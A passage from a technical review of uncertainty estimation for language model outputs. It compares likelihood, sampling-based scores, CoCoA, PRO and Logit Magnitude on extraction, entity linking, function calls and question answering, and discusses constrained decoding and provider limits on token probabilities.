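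This would explain why sampling works better on code than on SQL, but none of these studies tests it directly. A test would use the same models for both tasks and measure how often two wrong samples behave alike in each. Without such data, a developer can check a few dozen known errors to see whether the samples usually repeat them.

### Extracted records and linked table entries

Extraction turns a document into a record with named fields, often in JSON, a common text format for structured data. A score for the whole record isn't very useful to a reviewer because it doesn't show which fields to check. If a record has 20 fields and the model gives each value a probability of 0.98, the record has a likelihood of only 0.67. The obvious alternative is to score each field separately by adding up the negative log-probabilities of its tokens.

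Field scores have the same weakness as the likelihood of an answer that follows a reasoning trace, because each probability depends on what the model has already written. Suppose a model is 60% sure that an invoice comes from one supplier and 40% sure that it comes from another, and each supplier has one known address. Once the model has written the first supplier's name, the matching address has a probability near 1, but repeated extraction would produce that address only 60% of the time. Sampling can therefore reveal uncertainty about a later field that the field's own likelihood misses. Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to SQL with clause frequencies, but their work doesn't show how much it would help with documents.

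In entity linking, a related task, a model matches a table entry to an item in a knowledge base such as Wikidata. The model picks its answer from a list of candidates, so the answer has almost no alternative wordings. *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (Bono, Belotti and Palmonari, 2025) tested five models on 2,000 entries, most with at least 45 candidates, and ran each model ten times per entry at a temperature of 1.

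The models differed greatly in how often they repeated an error. TableLlama, a model specialised in tables, gave the same wrong answer all ten times on 3% of the entries and a mixture of wrong answers on 1%. For Llama 3.1 8B, these figures were 1% and 17%. TableLlama and Gemma 2 9B were the two models that most often answered correctly every time, but most of the entries they never got right were repeated errors, which no entropy over samples can detect.

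Bono and colleagues used the ten runs only for training. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the entropy of the ten answers from a single run, so a new entry needs only one run. The forest's inputs included the highest token probability and the token entropy at each of the first ten generated steps, and similar values for the fixed instruction at the end of the prompt. Some versions also used signals from the model's intermediate layers. Training did not require knowing the correct answers.

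The predictions are reportedly highly effective at detecting entries with low accuracy. This suggests that one run already contains much of the information that ten samples would provide about such closed choices. But the forest is trained to predict the uncertainty that sampling would give, so its target is zero uncertainty when the same error appears in every run. The test also defines accuracy as the average over all ten runs, whereas the experiments above grade one output. This definition favours any estimate of variation, because an entry with an accuracy of 50% must have varying answers.

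### When software enforces the format

Many systems guarantee valid output through constrained decoding. At each step, the software blocks every token that would break the format and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, which changes the sequence likelihood. For example, if a model gives a probability of 0.5 to an opening brace and 0.5 to ordinary prose, blocking the prose raises the brace's probability to 1 and lowers the sequence's negative log-likelihood by 0.69 nats.

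In general, let pₜ be the model's original probability for the chosen token at step t, and let Zₜ be the total probability of all the allowed tokens. The new probability is qₜ = pₜ / Zₜ, so

−Σ log qₜ = −Σ log pₜ − Σ (−log Zₜ).

The last sum measures how much probability the model gave to tokens that the format forbids. Losing it is harmless if the model would only have begun with "Here is the record", but harmful if it would have refused or asked a question. For function calls, G-NLL had its clearest lead when no available function fitted the request. The parsing errors in Ye and colleagues' benchmark indicate that the models weren't held to a strict format. Constrained decoding removes the choice between a call and prose, so that lead may not carry over to systems that use it.

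A restricted list of values can hide uncertainty in the same way. Suppose an invoice is in pounds, but the currency field accepts only dollars and euros. The model gives pounds a probability of 0.98, dollars 0.015 and euros 0.005. Blocking pounds and rescaling the other two raises the probability of dollars to 0.75 and lowers their negative log-likelihood from 4.20 to 0.29, so a wrong value that was very unlikely now looks fairly safe.

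Constrained decoding also distorts samples, because it enforces the format one step at a time. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin with A or B, but only 10% of its continuations after A fit the format, compared with 90% after B. If the model samples freely, one in ten of its valid outputs begins with A, but under constrained decoding half do. Agreement between constrained samples therefore doesn't measure how often the model would choose an answer among its valid unconstrained outputs.

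To correct the likelihood, developers can record each chosen token's probability before the software blocks any tokens. The sum of −log Zₜ can then serve as a separate warning that the format is forcing the model away from what it would have written. Developers who rely on a provider's interface need to find out which probabilities it returns. The studies above offer little evidence on how much this matters in practice. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Spider, likelihood had about the same AUROC for T5 with constrained decoding (0.720) as for Llama 3.1 8B (0.712), but the two models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of constrained decoding.

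## What to use under a limited budget or without token probabilities

Sequence likelihood adds almost no computation, because the model computes the token probabilities as it generates the answer. Sampling takes longer, but ten samples don't have to take ten times as long as one, because the model can process the prompt once for all of them and graphics processors can generate many outputs in parallel.

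### The cost of ten samples

In the function-calling benchmark of Ye and colleagues, generating ten samples per request took three hours, about 4.5 times as long as generating the greedy outputs. A multi-sample score for the greedy call requires both the samples and the greedy output, so it takes about 5.5 times as long as G-NLL.

How much longer ten samples take than one depends on the length of the prompt. Suppose processing the prompt takes as long as generating p outputs. Without parallel generation, ten samples take (p + 10)/(p + 1) times as long as one, which is 5.5 times for p = 1 but only 1.8 times for p = 10. Long function descriptions therefore reduce the relative time that extra samples add, provided that the samples share the prompt. Some interfaces don't allow this. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, a request to Claude through OpenAI's software library can return only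 one output, so a developer who wants ten samples has to send the prompt ten times.

If an interface can return several outputs per request, generating them together seems to work almost as well as sending separate requests. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* compared five outputs from one request with five separate requests. The average similarity between the outputs had an AUROC of 0.793 on TriviaQA in both cases. On SQuAD, it was 0.739 with one request and 0.758 with five.

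Comparing samples can take longer than generating them. For function calls, generating the samples for all eight models took three hours, but comparing them by entailment added hours for a single model. When Ye and colleagues instead compared the calls by exact text or abstract syntax tree (AST), a laptop computed the scores for one model and one set of requests in under a minute.

### Multiplying likelihood by disagreement

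If a system is going to pay for samples anyway, it can also use the likelihood of the answer it returns. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, derive such a score from minimum Bayes risk, a method that machine translation researchers use to pick the output with the lowest expected loss. Their loss for returning y* when the model might have written y is u(y*) × [1 − s(y*, y)]. Here u is a single-sample uncertainty score, such as G-NLL, and s is a similarity from 0 to 1. Averaging over M samples gives

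CoCoA(y*) = u(y*) × (1/M) Σ [1 − s(y*, yᵢ)].

In an earlier example, likelihood ranked a correct explanation, which had nine wordings with probability 0.1 each, as less certain than a wrong date with probability 0.5. The explanation has a negative log-likelihood of 2.30 and an expected dissimilarity to the samples of 0.1. For the date, these values are 0.69 and 0.5. Multiplying the two values gives 0.23 for the explanation and 0.35 for the date, which correctly ranks the explanation as more certain.

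Vashurin and colleagues tested the score on question answering, translation and summarisation with the base models Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) averaged over the three models.

| Score | Questions | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.453 | 0.379 | 0.272 |
| Perplexity | 0.420 | 0.421 | 0.243 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.406 | 0.339 | 0.068 |
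| Dissimilarity to the samples | 0.467 | 0.410 | 0.100 |
| CoCoA with likelihood | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.322 |
| CoCoA Light with likelihood | 0.481 | 0.499 | 0.303 |

CoCoA beat plain likelihood in all nine combinations of model and task. The gain was largest in translation, but switching from likelihood to perplexity would have achieved about a third of that gain without any samples. In question answering, the gain was only 0.04.

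*Systematic Evaluation* also tested CoCoA, with less favourable results. Using ten samples barely changed the AUROC on SQuAD and TriviaQA, lowered it on GSM8K, and raised it from 0.673 to 0.687 on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. The similarity model may have caused the drop on GSM8K, which consists of maths problems. Vashurin and colleagues warn that general-purpose similarity measures can miss subtle errors in precise reasoning, and two solutions that differ in one digit look nearly identical.

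In that evaluation, the researchers also tried accepting only answers with a rescaled CoCoA confidence above 0.8. On TriviaQA, this raised accuracy from 61% to 87% and kept 53% of the answers. But they didn't apply the same filter to likelihood alone, which might have improved accuracy as much without the samples. They also rescaled the confidence using the test questions' scores, so a developer can't simply adopt 0.8 as a threshold.

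CoCoA can't rank function calls by uncertainty when every sample matches the returned call. The dissimilarity is then zero, so its product with the likelihood term is also zero and all such calls tie. The score loses the information that G-NLL provides about them. Adding a small constant to the dissimilarity before multiplying would fix this by letting the likelihood rank these calls. Ye and colleagues didn't test CoCoA with or without the constant.

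Adding the two signals would also avoid the ties, but Vashurin and colleagues found that the sum performed worse than the product on their tasks. One likely reason is that the signals have different scales. The negative log-likelihood of a long output can exceed 20, while dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so the sum depends mostly on the likelihood.

CoCoA Light removes the need to sample for each new prompt. Vashurin and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the dissimilarity from the model's internal activity on the greedy answer. Training requires samples for a set of example prompts, but the correct answers don't need to be known. In the table, this version kept most of the gain. It suits a developer who runs an open model on many similar requests, since the training samples only have to be generated once.

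### Do the signals fail on different answers?

Combining two scores helps only if they misrank different answers. Suppose a system averages two scores that each have an AUROC of 0.75 and follow normal distributions with the same spread for right and wrong answers. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9 within the right answers and within the wrong answers, their average has an AUROC of 0.76. The AUROC rises to 0.78 if that correlation is 0.5, and to 0.83 if it is zero.

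*Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Xiong, Santilli and colleagues) found only moderate correlations between methods that performed similarly overall, so combining them can help. This doesn't require multiple samples. In the same experiments, a simple combination of single-sample features matched or outperformed the best existing methods. Similarly, Del and colleagues found that stated confidence and self-consistency work better together than apart.

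A signal that is useless alone can still improve another one. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries, the dissimilarity predicted by CoCoA Light had a PRR of −0.022, no better than chance, but multiplying it by the likelihood score raised the likelihood score's PRR from 0.328 to 0.358. A developer who tests each signal separately may therefore discard a useful one, although a difference of 0.03 on one model could also be luck.

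### Using several probable outputs

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, argue that the single most probable output is sometimes too little, because it can hide other plausible answers. Their score, PRO, approximates predictive entropy from the K most probable outputs, whose probabilities are p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ p_K:

PRO = −log p_K − Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / p_K)

This value can't exceed the true entropy. Every output outside the top K has a probability of at most p_K, so its negative log-probability is at least −log p_K, and PRO uses that lower bound for all of them. With K = 1, the formula becomes −log p₁, which G-NLL approximates.

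PRO can distinguish the first section's two prompts whose top answer has probability 0.6. One prompt has a single alternative at 0.4, and the other has forty at 0.01 each. G-NLL is 0.51 for both, but PRO with K = 2 equals their exact entropies, 0.67 and 2.15.

In practice, PRO ignores outputs with a probability below a threshold α, because Nguyen and colleagues regard them as noise. With their recommended default of 0.4, PRO keeps both answers to the first prompt, and the score is still 0.67. It keeps only the top answer to the second prompt, and the score is 0.51, although the entropy is three times as high as for the first. PRO may still predict errors well after this filtering, but its link to entropy no longer explains why.

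Nguyen and colleagues tested five models on three sets of questions. PRO had an average AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.715 for the likelihood of the top output. Two thirds of that gain came from Llama 2 13B, where PRO raised the AUROC from 0.684 to 0.802 on TriviaQA and from 0.600 to 0.716 on science questions. On the other four models, the average gain was 0.01.

When PRO's threshold α is above 0.5, PRO should match plain likelihood, because the probabilities of different outputs can't add up to more than 1 and so at most one output can exceed the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues chose α for each model and dataset using about 100 labelled questions. The best value was above 0.5 in 5 of the 15 cases, and in those 5 the AUROCs of PRO and likelihood differed by at most 0.002.

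PRO also far outperformed semantic entropy, which averaged 0.618. But Nguyen and colleagues computed semantic entropy from diverse beam search instead of the random samples it was designed for, so the result is weak evidence against sampling.

PRO doesn't use an entailment model, but it still generates ten outputs, like the weighted beam search described earlier, so it saves little computation compared with sampling when the answers are short. G-NLL is the better default because it needs only one output and no labelled questions. PRO is worth testing on a model whose likelihoods rank answers unusually badly, as Llama 2 13B's did.

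### Scoring an answer before it is finished

Zhu and colleagues propose an uncertainty score, Logit Magnitude, that can be computed before the output is complete. It measures the size of the largest positive logits at each token and averages the M highest token scores. Generation stops once those M tokens have stayed the same for a fixed number of steps. Logits contain information that probabilities lack, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. It is less clear why large logits should signal errors, since Zhu and colleagues argue only that tokens with large logits strongly influence the answer.

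The table compares AUROCs on questions about news articles and medical records.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Agreement between samples | Logit Magnitude, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, news | 0.761 | 0.766 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, medical | 0.667 | 0.601 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 4 4B, medical | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.740 |

On the medical questions, the Qwen model generated about 430 tokens per question for the sampling scores and 38 for Logit Magnitude. Nearly all of the saving came from using one output instead of ten. Stopping early saved only 12% to 25% of a single answer's tokens on the three datasets, with almost no loss of AUROC. Early stopping saves tokens only on rejected answers, because the system has to finish every answer it returns. Logit Magnitude failed for Llama 3 on medical records, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to poorly calibrated logits. They did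 not compare Logit Magnitude with G-NLL.

MetaUE is a small network trained to predict the score from the prompt alone. It reached an AUROC of 0.717 for Qwen3.5 4B on news questions. This could help a system decide to send a question to a stronger model before the first model answers. But the predicted score can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same prompt.

### When the provider hides token probabilities

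Likelihood, CoCoA and PRO require token probabilities, and Logit Magnitude requires logits. A developer who runs an open model always has both. For closed models, access to them depends on the model, the interface and the settings.

A user in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* obtained token probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. For the GPT-5 series, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* (2026) quotes an error message that token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2* (2026), got them from GPT-5.1 by switching reasoning off, but received an empty list after also requiring the output to follow a JSON format. A developer may have to give up both reasoning and guaranteed formatting to use likelihood with these models.

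Anthropic's 2025 documentation says that its OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for token probabilities. A user in *Get logprobs at output token level* received an error when requesting them from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* says that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface did not yet support them for Gemini. These reports predate the newest models, and providers change what they return, so developers should send a test request with the exact model and settings their system will use.

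Providers can also restrict sampling. Anthropic's compatible interface treats any temperature above 1 as 1, which rules out the setting of 1.5 that helped sampling most on function calls. According to a user in the thread about GPT-5.2, OpenAI fixed top_p at 0.98 for earlier GPT-5 models, but the user couldn't tell whether it still does so for later ones without disclosing it. A top_p of 0.98 limits each draw to the most probable tokens that together reach 98%. A token with a probability of 0.985 would then be drawn every time, and no number of samples could show the alternatives. On function calls, where most tokens have probabilities near 1, such a limit could make sampling much less informative.

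An open model can also assign token probabilities to a closed model's output, as in Ramachandran and Sarawagi's tests on database queries. The score reflects the open model's uncertainty, so the open model has to be good at the task.

### Function calls from text alone

Without token probabilities, you can still estimate uncertainty on function calls by sampling, which does only slightly worse than likelihood on most requests. Ye and colleagues computed self-consistency and discrete semantic entropy from the text of ten samples. These are the mean AUROCs over their eight open models, with G-NLL for comparison.

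| Requests | G-NLL | Self-consistency, exact text | Self-consistency, AST | Discrete semantic entropy, AST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Multiple | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Parallel | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Parallel-multiple | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| All four | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Simple and irrelevance | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| All five | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

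On answerable requests, losing access to token probabilities lowers AUROC by only 0.02 or 0.03 if a parser compares the calls (AST grouping). Self-consistency and entropy perform almost equally well, so a developer can use whichever is simpler. The loss is larger when some requests have no suitable function, and AST grouping doesn't help there. Counting the samples that make no call, as Malagnino and colleagues did, also needs only text and may detect more of the mistakes on these requests.

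Larger closed models may repeat their errors more consistently than these eight models, as DeepSeek-V3 appeared to do on trivia questions. Agreement between their samples would then be less informative.

Text-only scores can also measure how similar the sampled outputs are, instead of sorting them into groups. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao et al., 2025) applies this approach to question answering, summarization and database queries. Its scores needed no labelled data and could outperform the closest alternatives.

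### Choosing a score

For short answers from a model that exposes its token probabilities, the evidence supports starting with G-NLL. If G-NLL performs poorly on a few hundred labelled questions, the developer should first check whether the model keeps writing after it has answered, since fixing that is easier than paying for ten samples on every question.

Sampling is more useful for sentences, translations and summaries. CoCoA is a reasonable choice for these outputs because it improved on likelihood in every combination that Vashurin and colleagues tested, and CoCoA Light can reduce the computation needed at run time on an open model. When the output is a chain of reasoning that ends in a number, the software should compare the final numbers directly instead of using a general similarity model.

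If token probabilities are available, drawing ten samples is rarely worthwhile for function calls, especially when some requests may have no suitable function. It may be worthwhile for a system that withholds only a small share of its calls, but leaving syntax tokens out of the likelihood gives most of the same benefit without any sampling.

With a closed model, stated confidence is the cheapest starting point, and a second sample is the most useful addition if the model reasons at length. For function calls, the tests support using ten samples compared by AST. Thirty would be better where the temperature can't go above 1, but that many are probably worthwhile only when an error in the action would be serious.
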